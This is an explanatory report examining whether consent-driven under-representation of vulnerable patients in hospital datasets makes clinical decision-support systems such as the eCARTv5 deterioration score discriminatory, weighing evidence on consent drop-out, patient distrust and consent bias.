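# How under-representation of vulnerable patients in health datasets can make clinical decision-support systems discriminatory

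## The systems, the data and the claim of discrimination

A clinical decision-support system is software that uses patient data to suggest a diagnosis, a risk estimate, a priority or a treatment to a clinician. Many newer systems learn from the records of past patients, so their advice depends partly on whose records the developers had. Some patients are less likely than others to be in those records. If a system works less well for them as a result, they may receive worse care.

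Leimstädtner, Sörries and Müller-Birn (2024) argue in *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* that the way hospitals ask for consent to data use can keep vulnerable patients out of the data, and that systems trained on the remaining data may discriminate against those patients.

The clinician formally still makes the decision, and in the United States this affects how the law treats the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that a 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. One condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), is that the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician need not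 rely primarily on the recommendation.

### How a risk score learns from past patients

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, and nurses have long used scores to spot them early. Staff can calculate the simplest scores by hand, adding up points for abnormal vital signs. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learned score for the same purpose.

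The training data came from 901,491 adult admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois, with each stay cut into eight-hour blocks. Each block had up to 97 facts known at its start, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and nurses' notes. The data also recorded the outcome, which was whether the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care during the block. An algorithm then built a long series of small decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the trees before it. It found the link between fast breathing and danger in the records, without a rule written by a person, and the highest breathing rate of the previous 24 hours became one of the most important inputs.

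For a new patient, the software repeats the calculation each time an observation enters the record. It converts the resulting probability into a score from 0 to 100, meant to warn of death or intensive care within 24 hours. Churpek and colleagues tested it on almost 1.8 million past admissions to 21 hospitals in other states, and then on about 206,000 new ones. In the larger test, a threshold of 93 flagged 51.8% of the observations that preceded a deterioration, and 9.0% of the flags were correct. This was a better trade-off than the hand-calculated scores achieved, but machine-learned scores do not always do better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of six scores over 362,926 hospital encounters, ranked an eCART model first but found that one of the simple scores beat the two other machine-learned ones.

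### Three ways a record enters a dataset

Training a model on hospital records is a secondary use of the data, which were recorded for care. Hospitals and researchers can do this in three ways.

Hospitals can ask each patient and use the record only if the patient agrees (opt-in). German university hospitals do this with a broad consent form, a single agreement that covers future research not yet specified. Leimstädtner and colleagues describe a paper form of six to nine pages that patients receive on admission. Under an opt-out, the hospital uses the record unless the patient objects. Hospitals can also use records without asking, usually after an ethics board has agreed. The eCARTv5 data were obtained this way, since every ethics board involved waived study-specific consent.

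The three routes leave out different people. Patients who are too ill, rushed or confused to answer are excluded under opt-in but included under opt-out. Where nobody asks for consent, no one is missing because they refused, but people who never reached the hospital are still absent, and those with thin records are only partly represented. An argument about consent therefore applies only to systems whose training data depended on consent, which eCARTv5's did not.

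### Vulnerability and two kinds of uncertainty

Research ethics has no agreed definition of a vulnerable person. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, a systematic review of policy documents, found widely varying meanings, mostly tied to particular research situations. The older approach was to list categories of vulnerable people, such as children, prisoners, pregnant women and the poor. *Vulnerability, social value and the equitable sharing of benefits from research* contrasts this "categorical" approach with a "contextual" one, which holds that anyone can be vulnerable in some situations.

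The contextual view suits consent to data use better. On this view, a vulnerable patient is someone whose illness, language, poverty, stigma or dependence makes it harder to protect their own interests in a given setting. A patient who speaks little German is at a much greater disadvantage when reading a nine-page legal form than when a nurse takes their blood pressure. Dependence works similarly. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of psychiatric inpatients, notes that ethicists have treated reliance on the institution as a source of vulnerability in its own right, as well as worrying about patients' capacity to decide.

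Labelling patients as vulnerable can itself exclude them from research. The World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of ethics for medical research, in 2024. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), the new text acknowledges that vulnerability may be "contextual and dynamic" and that excluding vulnerable people by default has left enormous gaps in medical knowledge. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* adds that the gaps were worst for women, children and people from historically marginalised racial and ethnic groups. In those cases, researchers excluded patients who had not refused to take part.

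"Uncertainty" also has two meanings here. Patient uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether to share data or what will follow if they do. For example, Leimstädtner and colleagues interviewed an inpatient who wanted to help others but balked at what a health insurer might learn. Model uncertainty is the uncertainty in a model's prediction. A system may put a patient's risk at 10% when the few similar cases in its training data would fit 3% or 25% almost as well. Patient uncertainty can increase model uncertainty, but only indirectly, when so many doubtful patients withhold their data that the training data include few people like them.

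### The claim and its source

Leimstädtner and colleagues make their claim in one conditional sentence in their paper's closing discussion. If vulnerable people stay out of the data, for instance because they have doubts or unmet information needs, the dataset may contain too few members of marginalised groups, and clinical decision-support systems could then systematically discriminate against those groups. An unmet information need is something a patient needs to know or understand before deciding but has not been told in a usable form.

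The paper argues for this sequence but does not measure it. It is about designing a better consent screen, which the team developed through patient workshops, an online experiment and trials in which twelve inpatients made a hypothetical choice. The team did not count who was missing from a real dataset, train a model or follow anyone's care. Their interviews bear on the first step, from unmet needs through doubt to refusal, and the later steps are inferred. The sentence also moves from "vulnerable" individuals to "marginalized groups", which need not be the same people. A frightened patient from a well-represented group can refuse without making any group under-represented.

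They cite Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2024) for the claim. *Data Stewardship in Clinical Computer Security* concerns a New York clinic that helps survivors of partner abuse whose abusers track or harass them through technology. Tseng and colleagues interviewed 28 support workers about how they handle clients' data. They then showed seven clients and seven of the clinic's volunteers mock-ups of two tools. One would let clients view and annotate their own records, and the other would let them decide, request by request, who may use those records. "Clinical" in the title refers to a computer-security clinic, and the study involved no clinical decision-support system.

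Tseng and colleagues come close to the claim in two passages, both of which draw on other people's work. In their background section, they warn that datasets behind automated social decisions may entrench the oppression of marginalised people. In their discussion, they cite a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, to say that government biobanks under-represent minority populations, who are often less comfortable donating data. Their paper therefore supports the concern in general terms but provides no evidence that consent procedures lead to discriminatory software.

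The findings of Tseng and colleagues complicate the first step of the argument. Support workers described clients hurrying through consent to get the help they came for, and the clients barely remembered being asked. Poor information can evidently lead people to agree quickly as well as to refuse. The clients were also more willing to share their records than the volunteers were. But the team approached only clients who had agreed to earlier research, and it excluded those whose main language was not English. As Tseng and colleagues acknowledge, their results do not cover people who would have declined to take part, and those are the people whose absence is at issue.

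### The chain, link by link

The claim could still be right. It needs evidence from elsewhere, though, and for every one of its steps:

1. Unmet information needs leave some patients uncertain, and uncertain patients refuse or never answer, so their records stay out of the data.
2. These exclusions fall more heavily on some groups, whose share of the dataset drops below their share of the patients on whom hospitals will use the system.
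3. The model makes worse predictions for the under-represented groups.
4. The worse predictions lead to worse care.
5. Nothing justifies the resulting disadvantage, so that it amounts to discrimination.

The second link is partly arithmetic. If a group makes up a share *s* of eligible patients, and a fraction *c* of the group and a fraction *d* of everyone else consent, the group's share of the dataset is *sc* / (*sc* + (1 − *s*)*d*). For a group that makes up 20% of eligible patients, the share falls to 13.5% if half of the group and 80% of other patients consent. If half of the group and half of other patients consent, the dataset is much smaller than the eligible population, but the group's share stays at 20%. A high overall refusal rate is therefore little evidence of under-representation without a breakdown by group.

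The eCARTv5 results are a reason not to take the third link for granted. Churpek and colleagues report accuracy as the area under the curve, which is roughly the chance that the score ranks a case that ends in deterioration above one that does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. American Indian and Alaska Native patients' share of the training data was less than half their share of the larger test set, and their figure, 0.814, was the lowest of any racial group. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients' share of the training data was about half their share of the test set, with only 666 admissions, yet their figure was the highest, at 0.862. White patients were also under-represented, at 55% of training admissions against 78% in the test set. Their figure was close to the average, which is unsurprising given that the model was trained on nearly half a million of their admissions.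 A group's share of the training data evidently does not determine accuracy by itself. However, this is one score, built largely on bodily measurements, and the comparison cannot show whether more data from American Indian and Alaska Native patients would have raised their figure.

On the fourth link, Churpek and colleagues caution that an accurate score improves outcomes only if it prompts clinicians to act and the deterioration was preventable. By the same reasoning, a missed alarm does little harm if the nurse has already noticed that the patient is deteriorating, but a lot of harm on a ward where staff have come to wait for the alarm. Clinicians can also overrule a bad score, but Churpek and colleagues concede that models of this type are hard to interpret, which makes a bad score harder to recognise.

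### When unequal accuracy becomes discrimination

A gap in accuracy between groups is not enough to show that a system is discriminatory. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, trained on fully representative data, will generally perform differently across groups, because illness and its causes are distributed differently within each group.

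In an invented example, a score gives every patient's true risk of deterioration, which is either 40% or 10%, and raises an alarm above 30%. In group A, 500 of 1,000 patients are at the higher risk. The score flags those 500, of whom 200 deteriorate, and misses the 50 who deteriorate among the rest. In group B, only 200 of 1,000 are at the higher risk, so the score catches 80 deteriorations and misses another 80. It detects 80% of cases in group A and 50% in group B, although it treats patients with the same risk identically and an alarm indicates a 40% risk in both groups. To close the gap, the hospital would have to send staff to low-risk patients in group B while ignoring patients at the same risk in group A.

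Whether the gap is unfair depends partly on its cause. If patients in group B only look low-risk because nurses count their breathing less often, better measurement would have caught some of the 80, and the hospital could have prevented the harm. It also depends on the available alternative. eCARTv5 was less accurate for patients with heart failure (0.810) than for patients overall (0.834), but the better of the two hand-calculated scores in the study reached only 0.750 for them, so withdrawing the new score for the sake of equality would leave them worse off. Pfohl and colleagues treat fairness as a matter of how an intervention using the model affects people's outcomes, rather than as a property of the model. On that view, a gap in accuracy becomes discrimination when it disadvantages a group in care without good reason, though courts apply their own, more formal tests.

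Equal figures can also mislead. Pfohl and colleagues point out that an accurate model can still widen disparities, and that a model may look accurate on data distorted by selection but be systematically wrong about the wider population. Developers usually test a system on the same kind of records they trained it on. If the patients it would fail never entered those records, the test will not show a gap.

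## How unmet information needs and uncertainty keep patients out

Under opt-in, a patient's record can be left out of a dataset long before the patient has a chance to refuse. Someone has to select the patient, judge whether they are able to consent, reach them, explain the form and ask. Leimstädtner and colleagues focus mainly on the explanation and the patient's answer, so the importance of their argument depends on how many patients get that far.

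In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, Fischer-Rosinský, Eienbröker and colleagues (2025) counted patients at each step of the consent process in four German university hospitals, in Berlin, Regensburg, Freiburg and Lübeck. From September to December 2022, study nurses, who work on research rather than care, tried to obtain broad consent from a systematic sample of emergency patients and recorded the reasons when they could not.

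| Step | Patients remaining | Patients lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 1,138 | – |
| Seen and assessed by a nurse | 906 | 232 |
| Judged able to consent | 553 | 353 |
| Contacted | 535 | 18 |
| Agreed | 313 | 222 |

Of the patients contacted, 58.5% consented, but they made up only 27.5% of the sample. Of the 825 patients lost, 603 dropped out before anyone asked for their consent. Even if all 220 recorded refusers had agreed, the hospitals would have had consent from less than half of the sample.

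Some of the 313 agreements were hypothetical. Berlin and Lübeck lacked the approvals and data infrastructure to use the form, so patients there first agreed to join the study and then said whether they would sign the form. Some found the double request confusing. Saying yes hypothetically did not commit patients to anything, which may have inflated the figure, but the extra request may also have put off people who would have signed the real form.

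### Selection, assessment and contact

German university hospitals rarely offer the broad consent form to outpatients, according to Fischer-Rosinský and colleagues. Outpatients make up more than half of emergency patients. The study set out to include them, but three of the four sites sampled every fifth patient only during the study nurse's working hours, so someone who arrived in Berlin at 3 a.m., for example, could not be among the study's 1,138 patients.

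*Information Mode–Dependent Success Rates of Obtaining German Medical Informatics Initiative–Compliant Broad Consent* (Hans, Kleinekort and colleagues, 2024) describes how Freiburg sampled every thirtieth patient around the clock. The nurses worked weekday office hours, so they had to contact many patients later, on a ward or by telephone. They failed to reach 157 of the 419 sampled patients within 30 days. Some had wrong contact details in their records, some never answered, and the nurses missed others during their hospital stay, all for reasons unrelated to what patients thought about sharing data.

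The largest group of patients lost across the four hospitals was the 353 whom nurses judged unable to consent. Nurses could give more than one reason for each patient. Language barriers accounted for 35.4%, inability to understand the nature and scope of the study, for example because of mental overload or poor attention, for 21.5%, and being under 18 for 14.4%. Isolation for infection and poor general health came next, followed by other reasons, including intoxication, terminal illness and impaired sight or hearing.

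A patient who cannot read the consent form has an unmet information need almost by definition. The Medical Informatics Initiative, the government-funded programme behind the form, has since published versions in English, Turkish, Arabic and plain German. Fischer-Rosinský and colleagues did not use them because some came out only while the study was running, the hospitals all needed approval for the same version, and the nurses could not hold the conversation in several languages. About 125 people were therefore recorded as unable to consent partly because the hospitals could not ask them in a language they understood. This is probably the clearest case in the study of missing information keeping patients out. These patients are not counted among the refusals, and it is unknown how many would have agreed.

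Inability to understand the study is harder to interpret, because it depends on the length and difficulty of the information as well as on the patient, and the nurses relied on their own impression. The share of patients judged unable to consent ranged from 36.3% at one hospital to 66.7% at another. These percentages must use a different base from the table, where 353 of 1,138 is 31%. Differences between the hospitals' patients may explain some of the spread, but Fischer-Rosinský and colleagues concede that other nurses might have judged differently, and that the study's nurses sometimes changed their minds during a conversation. Whether a confused but willing patient is included in the data could therefore depend on the hospital.

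*If it wasn't for us, there would be no data* (Bedenik, Geaney and colleagues, 2025) draws on focus groups with 35 people in Ireland, including researchers, clinicians and patients. One researcher predicted that people with cognitive difficulties, less education or lower health literacy would always be less involved in consent. This is an informed opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the German nurses' reasons for exclusion.

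### Refusing, and never answering

The recorded reason for most of the 220 refusals is ambiguous. Nurses noted that 59.1% of those who refused did not feel able to consent at that time. Another 16.4% were not interested in the study, and 10.9% refused to take part in any study.

"Not able at this time" could mean that the patient had unresolved doubts, was in pain, was frightened about a diagnosis, was listening for their name or wanted to end the conversation politely. The remedy depends on the reason. A patient in pain may have no questions and might sign happily a week later, whereas a patient who is worried about who will see the data needs an answer whenever the hospital asks. Participants in focus groups held by Bedenik and colleagues also raised the problem of timing, since hospitals tend to ask for consent when patients are at their most vulnerable.

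Of the 24 patients in Freiburg who did not consent, 19 declined to hear the information about broad consent, and the other five rejected every part of the form. A clearer explanation could hardly have changed the minds of the 19 who never heard one, although some may have declined because they expected it to be long. These numbers are small and come from one hospital.

A larger group in Freiburg, 59 patients, agreed in conversation to take part but never returned a signed form. Under the opt-in rule they were left out, even though they had not refused. Nurses had informed 57 of them by telephone after they went home, which was more than half of all the patients informed that way. Of the 42 patients informed face to face, only two dropped out. Some of the 59 may have developed doubts after reading the papers at home, and others may never have got round to posting the form.

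Hans and colleagues contrast the 45% of eligible patients who consented in Freiburg with rates of 79% and 87% in earlier simulations. Most of the gap comes from these unreturned forms. Among patients with a recorded decision, 74% consented, not far below the simulated rates. Asking people what they would do therefore misses one of the main ways they drop out.

In-person conversations in Freiburg lasted about 32 minutes on average and telephone calls about nine. Patients who had longer conversations were more likely to consent, as one would expect if answering questions relieves doubt. However, the estimate of this association is based on 92 patients and is extremely imprecise. The measured time also ran until patients had confirmed their decision in writing, so the paperwork for consenting may have lengthened the conversations.

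Patients who sign the consent form may still agree to share only part of their record, because the form has separate modules. Fischer-Rosinský and colleagues had complete paperwork for 225 of the patients who consented. Of these, 90.2% allowed researchers to use their future clinical data, 84.4% their past clinical data and 65.3% their future biological samples. A developer who needed medical histories would lose about one in six of these patients, even though they count as having consented.

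### Unanswered questions among those who agreed

If unmet information needs drive refusal, patients who refuse should have more of them than patients who agree. The German project did not measure this, but there is good evidence about the patients who agreed. *Feasibility, comprehension and applicability of broad consent in the emergency department* (Eienbröker, Fischer-Rosinský and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 patients whom a researcher observed throughout the procedure at the same four hospitals. The sessions lasted between 12 and 117 minutes, including waiting, treatment and questionnaires.

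Patients received the information in poor conditions. One received it in a corridor, amid snoring, heart monitors and people calling for a nurse. Another had to rewind the information video because the waiting area was noisy. A doctor came to take a third patient for a scan while the video was still running. Several patients groaned at the amount of material, which seemed "endless" to them, and one asked to skip the video. Some would not answer questions without checking with their companion.

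The patients asked basic questions. One asked whether broad consent involved something "physical", and others wanted to know who could see the data, whether it would leave the hospital and what the health insurer had to do with it. In written comments, patients mentioned leaks to insurers and employers and a fear that consenting would mean extra examinations. These are unmet information needs, yet all 12 patients consented.

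The questionnaires show the same thing on a larger scale. Of the 225 consenting patients who returned one, 20 said they had not understood the written information, mostly because it was too long or contained too much information. They had signed anyway or, at sites where consent was hypothetical, said they would. Many of the others probably understood less than they believed. When Fischer-Rosinský and colleagues asked the same patients which modules they had just agreed to, between 9.8% and 16.4% gave an answer for each module that did not match their consent form, usually because they had forgotten agreeing to it.

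Like the clients of the New York clinic, these patients agreed despite their unmet information needs. Some people barely want the information. One observed patient offered to sign "straight away" because he supported the research. Illness can also make people more likely to agree. The background section of *Ethical, Legal, and Practical Concerns Surrounding the Implemention of New Forms of Consent*, a German interview study, describes earlier interviews in which some experts feared that distressed patients would consent under undue influence or in the false hope of a direct benefit. There was little sign of pressure in the emergency departments, where only one patient reported agreeing for fear of worse treatment.

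Eienbröker and colleagues acknowledge that they had no information from patients who declined to take part, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. The 20 patients who did not understand make up 8.9% of those surveyed, but the share among refusers could be several times higher or about the same. The nurses noted that some patients refused to read the information because there was too much text, and that one left because of the length of the procedure and the setting. These notes suggest that overload drives some people away, but they do not show how many.

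### How doubt turns into refusal

Leimstädtner and colleagues asked patients about this more directly in three workshops in 2022, each three hours long. The first was attended by five patient representatives who had a rare disease themselves or in the family. The other two were attended by eleven inpatients from a psychosomatic unit, which treats physical and psychological illness together.

Participants generally thought that sharing medical data was essential for healthcare, but they objected to how hospitals asked for it. Important points were hard to find in the forms' long, complex paragraphs, and hospitals gave them too little time to decide. Repeated requests made them feel that their data no longer belonged to them and caused consent fatigue, in which people grow weary of being asked and stop engaging with the question. Stigma around some conditions and existing scepticism about medical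 institutions made them want to know more before sharing sensitive data.

The complaint about time contrasts with the findings from the emergency departments, where 94.0% of the consenting patients surveyed said they had had enough time. The most likely explanation is that the two groups differ. The emergency patients had just consented, while the workshop participants had spent three hours examining what was wrong with the process, and many had a condition they might reasonably want to keep private.

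The team's later interviews about its consent screen suggest how uncertainty leads patients to refuse. The information patients want depends on what they care about. Someone who mainly wants to help others needs little, and one participant asked only where to sign. Someone who cares about privacy has specific questions. Participants mentioned health insurers, the 30 years for which researchers may keep the data, the extent of disclosure and the chance that research might reveal a life-threatening illness. If the form leaves such a question unanswered, the patient remains uncertain and tends to choose what seems least risky, which is usually to refuse. A patient may therefore refuse even though they would like to contribute. The insurer's involvement alone "ruined it all" for the inpatient who balked at it.

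This account is plausible, and it explains why the same form can be far too long for one patient and not informative enough for another. But it is based on a few people, most of them from one unit of one hospital, making a decision that had no consequences. The team also acknowledges that it may have held too few workshops to hear every relevant view. The patients who took part had all agreed to spend part of a Sunday on research, so they were unlikely to include those who want no involvement in research.

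### Distrust that more information may not change

One clear sentence on the form might have removed the inpatient's worry about insurers. Other patients understand what a hospital plans to do with their data but do not trust it to keep to that plan, or have good reason to fear the consequences if it does not. Both kinds of patient may refuse, and their refusals will look the same in the hospital's records.

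In *Beyond trust*, Mulrine, Blell and Murtagh (2021) looked for people whom earlier consultations on health data had left out. Mulrine spent six months in 2019 with ten community organisations in north-east England that worked with groups including asylum seekers, transgender people, women leaving abusive partners and men recovering from addiction. To protect the participants, the team merged their accounts into composite stories. In one, a midwife notices that a pregnant asylum seeker has undergone genital mutilation. When the woman gets home, a police officer and a social worker are waiting at her door. She had believed that what she told health staff was confidential.

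In that story, the woman becomes more distrustful because she has learned how the system works. A hospital could truthfully explain that a safeguarding report is different from research use, but she would still have to trust the hospital to keep her data where it said it would. Other participants said they would stop seeking care altogether if the health service shared their records with the department that decides benefit claims. Mulrine and colleagues therefore reject the "deficit model", the idea that people object to data-sharing because they know too little about it. They cite a study of ethnic minority students in which learning more about genetic research made them more worried about privacy and discrimination.

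Participants asked who would decide what was shared and what would happen after a privacy violation. According to Mulrine and colleagues, there were no clear answers to these questions in the United Kingdom at the time. These are unmet information needs, but rewriting a leaflet cannot meet them until somebody has settled the rules.

Explaining data sharing to patients does not always reassure them, and the most direct evidence of this comes from people with HIV. Ford, Goddard and colleagues (2025), in *I don’t see a reason why we should be hidden from view*, recruited 37 of them through British charities for online discussion groups. Each group first heard one presentation on the law, risks and safeguards and another on the benefits of sharing HIV data, and could question the researchers. This is far more explanation than a patient gets on admission to hospital, but participants were still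 not reassured that their data would be safe. They knew that hackers had broken into supposedly secure systems, and some had experienced discrimination or breaches of confidentiality themselves, including one who described a breach followed by a "complete cover up".

Yet most of the people with HIV supported research with their data. They asked for evidence of good conduct over time: openness about who receives the data, consequences for breaking the rules, and people with HIV on the panels that make the decisions. Several were content for drug companies to have the data, since those companies' products kept them alive, but objected to insurers, who in their experience still treated people with HIV differently. The psychosomatic inpatient also worried about insurers, but mainly needed to know what their role was. A sentence on the form explaining that role would probably do much less to reassure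 someone whom insurers have already treated differently.

Ford and colleagues did not record participants' views before the presentations, so the presentations may have changed some of those views. The participants had also volunteered to discuss data-sharing for two hours in return for a voucher, so people with the deepest distrust presumably stayed away.

The two problems often occur together. In *Identifying and resolving ethical challenges related to the enrollment of black individuals*, Black Americans consulted about kidney disease registries were unsure what a registry was for and suspected that researchers would benefit more than they would. Black men in Britain who took part in *Understanding Barriers to Engagement With a Prostate Cancer Research and Genetic Risk* explained their community's distrust by pointing to past abuses, such as the use of Henrietta Lacks's cells without her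 permission. But they agreed that more could be done to inform and reassure people about how researchers handle data, which suggests that information may be necessary for such patients but not sufficient.

Some people have rarely been invited to take part in research. Almost none of the participants in *Determinants of mistrust in digital health research and approaches to address them*, a study of Muslim ethnic minorities in Britain, had taken part in health research before. One said that medical teams had often visited the mosque to talk about health, but that this was the first research group to come. Participants felt excluded from research and doubted that it would benefit their community, and a better explanation of the consent form would not address either concern.

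These interview studies show that informed distrust exists and is often reasonable. None of them counted actual decisions about hospital records, so they can't show what share of refusals it accounts for. To find out, a hospital would have to ask people who refuse what they had understood, what they still wanted to know and whether any answer would have changed their minds. The German nurses' forms did not include these questions, and a patient who has just refused does not have to answer them.

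## How patients who consent differ from those who do not

The German nurses recorded how patients dropped out of the consent process, but whether the resulting dataset is skewed depends on how closely the patients who stayed in resemble those who dropped out. Consent bias is a systematic difference between the patients who agree to data use and all patients eligible to be asked. Researchers can measure it without knowing anyone's motives, because a refusal, an unanswered letter and a form that staff never offered all leave the patient out of the dataset.

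### Comparing patients whose records are closed

Patients who consent are difficult to compare with those who refuse, because researchers are not allowed to open the records of those who refuse. *REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) studied 44,819 adults to whom Geneva's university hospital had posted a consent form after a stay. Of these, 10,299 signed, 2,761 wrote back to refuse and 28,676 never replied. The rest had died or had an invalid address. Hospital policy allowed the team to analyse the records of people who had not replied, but not of those who had refused, so the study compares only those who signed with those who never replied.

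Some studies have been able to include data on patients who did not consent. BeoNet-Halle, a network of German outpatient practices, extracts anonymous records for all patients. For those who sign a broad consent form, it extracts more detailed records, with a code in place of the name. *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025) compares the patients who signed with the other patients of the same practice. *Requirement for written informed consent and selection bias* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a veterans' hospital in Durham, North Carolina, where the ethics board waived consent for a study that only read medical charts. Staff asked the same men for written consent to a second study, which involved blood samples and questionnaires. Because of the waiver, the researchers could look up the biopsy results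 of the men who had not signed.

Hospitals and health services can also release counts of who agreed, by age or birthplace for example, without giving researchers access to anyone's record. Researchers can also assign patients at random to opt-in or opt-out recruitment and compare the two samples. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes such a trial among patients with angina, in which 38% came to a research clinic under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. The opt-out group was in poorer health, which implies that opt-in recruitment had missed some of the sicker patients.

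These methods have limits. Anonymous extracts do not show whether a patient refused or was never asked, unless staff recorded it. The Durham men may have objected to the needle or the questionnaire and not to the use of their records. Consent bias is also defined relative to the eligible group, so a hospital that excludes confused or unconscious patients from the start can have little consent bias and still have a dataset without them.

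### Why a high consent rate is not enough

The size of the error depends on how many people are missing and on how different they are. If a fraction *r* of eligible patients consent, then for any characteristic that one can average or count:

consenters' average − true average = (1 − *r*) × (consenters' average − non-consenters' average)

*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, a systematic review by de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), includes a study of a New Zealand breast cancer registry in which 89.6% of 9,244 patients with invasive cancer consented. The cancer was metastatic, meaning it had spread to other parts of the body, in 3% of those who consented and 13% of those who did not. About 4% of all the patients had metastatic disease, so the consented data understate the rate by only about one percentage point. But they leave out about a third of the patients with metastatic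 disease, compared with about a tenth of patients overall.

A high consent rate is least reassuring for rare conditions, because a dataset that covers 95% of patients could, in principle, contain nobody with a condition that affects 1% of them. National figures can also hide local gaps. Patients in England can opt out of the use of their records for research and planning. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found in *NHS national data opt-outs* that 4.97% of the population had opted out by the end of June 2021, with the share ranging from 2.31% in one local area to 11.35% in another. They add that opt-outs can distort relationships in the data as well as counts. If anxiety and a rare cancer both make people more likely to opt out, the remaining data may show a link between them where none exists.

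Conversely, a low consent rate can leave some characteristics almost untouched. In Durham only 56% of the men signed, yet 59% of those who signed were Black, against 61% of those who did not, so the racial mix of the consented sample was nearly right. Its disease rate was not. Biopsies found prostate cancer in 58% of the men who signed and 69% of the others, so the consented sample understates the true rate of 63% by five points. (Zheng and colleagues also give an adjusted odds ratio of 0.41 for cancer among signatories. It lies outside the range of their separate figures for Black men, 0.78, and other men, 0.53, so the plain percentages are a safer guide.)

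Although the men who signed had the correct racial mix, the difference in cancer rates between men who signed and men who did not was larger among non-Black men than among Black men. Data from the signatories alone would therefore exaggerate how much higher Black men's risk is. The statistical evidence for this is weak for prostate cancer overall but stronger for low-grade cancers. Still, it is a reason to check more than each group's share of a dataset, since the members who consent may differ from those who do not.

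### What the pooled studies found

De Man and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of real decisions about the reuse of health records, leaving out surveys of what people said they would do. Thirteen used opt-in, one used opt-out and one compared the two. The 13 opt-in studies covered 72,418 people and had an average consent rate of 84%, with larger studies given more weight. In the opt-out study, which covered 2,463 people, the rate was 96.8%.

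The 84% figure is less reliable than it looks. About two-thirds of the people came from two American studies, published in 1998 and 2000, and in one of them researchers asked for consent from parents who had just completed a telephone interview about vaccinations. Consent rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%, with a median of 66%, so the German emergency departments' rate of 58.5% of contacted patients is not unusually low.

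The one direct comparison was a trial in South Australia that randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to an opt-in or opt-out system for linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. Researchers could use 21% of the records under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out, where the other 4.4% of mothers objected. Because assignment was random, a similar share of the opt-in mothers would presumably have objected, which leaves about three-quarters of them who were excluded only because they didn't reply. Some of these mothers may still have disliked the idea, since objecting takes effort and some in the opt-out group may have disliked it without acting on it.

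Seven of the 15 studies compared people who consented with those who did not, using statistical methods that de Man and colleagues judged sound. The Australian trial counts in both columns here.

| Characteristic | Consenters under opt-in | Consenters under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older in 1 study, younger in 2, no difference in 3 | Younger in 1, no difference in 1 |
| Sex | More often male in 1, no difference in 3 | Less often male in 1, no difference in 1 |
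| Education | Higher in 2 | No difference in 1 |
| Income | Higher in 1, no difference in 1 | No difference in 1 |
| Socioeconomic status | Higher in 1, no difference in 1 | No difference in 1 |
| Health | Better in 2, no difference in 1, unclear in 1 | No difference in 1 |

De Man and colleagues conclude that people who opt in are more likely to be male, better educated, better off and healthier. Each part of that conclusion rests on one or two studies. The finding about sex comes from British patients with anaemia. One of the two findings on education comes from young people in Dutch secure residential care. That study lacked education data for 47% of those who refused and 18% of those who agreed. The evidence on health is somewhat better. It includes the breast cancer registry and a Dutch study of people prescribed an epilepsy drug, in which those who did not consent had more chronic illness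 and were more likely to take antidepressants.

The evidence on opt-out is even weaker. The Australian trial found no difference in education or income, but it compared 540 mothers with only 25, so it could have detected only a very large difference. Its researchers did not test whether bias was greater under opt-in than under opt-out. The other study, from Minnesota, used an unusual form of opt-out in which researchers wrote to every patient asking for a yes or a no, sent three reminders and counted silence as agreement, as state law then allowed. Opt-out must limit consent bias to some extent because so few people are missing, but these two studies cannot show that those few are typical, and De Man and colleagues themselves advise caution.

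### When sicker patients sign more, and when they sign less

In the Halle records, patients who consented had more chronic illness and used more care than the others, contrary to the picture of the healthy volunteer. Brütting and colleagues compared 439 patients who had given broad consent with 4,595 others seen in 2022 at the same practice of eight general practitioners. Of those who consented, 76.1% had at least one chronic condition, against 51.6% of the others. They averaged 15.0 contacts with a doctor during the year, against 9.2, and 74.0% had a referral to a specialist, against 44.4%. The proportion of women was about the same. Average age differed by only two years, but people in their seventies were over-represented among those who consented, while people aged 80 or more made up 5.5% of them and 11.1% of the others.

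Sick patients may have been more willing to contribute, or they may have been at the practice more often. Medical assistants asked for consent during routine appointments, and nobody recorded how many people they approached or how many declined. If there were a 1% chance at each contact that an assistant would ask and the patient would sign, a patient with three contacts would have a 3% chance of ending up in the dataset and a patient with fifteen a 14% chance, even if both were equally willing. Brütting and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart and plan to have researchers do the recruiting in future. Their comparison covers one practice and does not adjust for age.

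Every patient in Geneva received the same letter, so attendance at the front desk cannot explain the results there. Of the patients who signed, 25.4% had a moderate burden of other illnesses on a standard index, against 17.1% of those who did not reply. Cancer was nearly twice as common among those who signed, but dementia (1.4% against 2.0%) and drug abuse (1.5% against 2.0%) were less common. Patients with a long physical illness may be more likely to sign because they feel they owe something to research or have more dealings with the hospital. Patients with dementia may be unable to deal with the letter.

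The kind of illness may explain why the studies disagree. Illness that brings people into regular contact with their doctors seems to increase consent, whereas illness that is advanced, stigmatised or affects the mind seems to reduce it. The New Zealand registry fits this pattern, since a clinician asked for consent at the first hospital visit and may have been reluctant to raise it with someone whose cancer had already spread. The registry's data do not distinguish patients who declined from those who never received the form.

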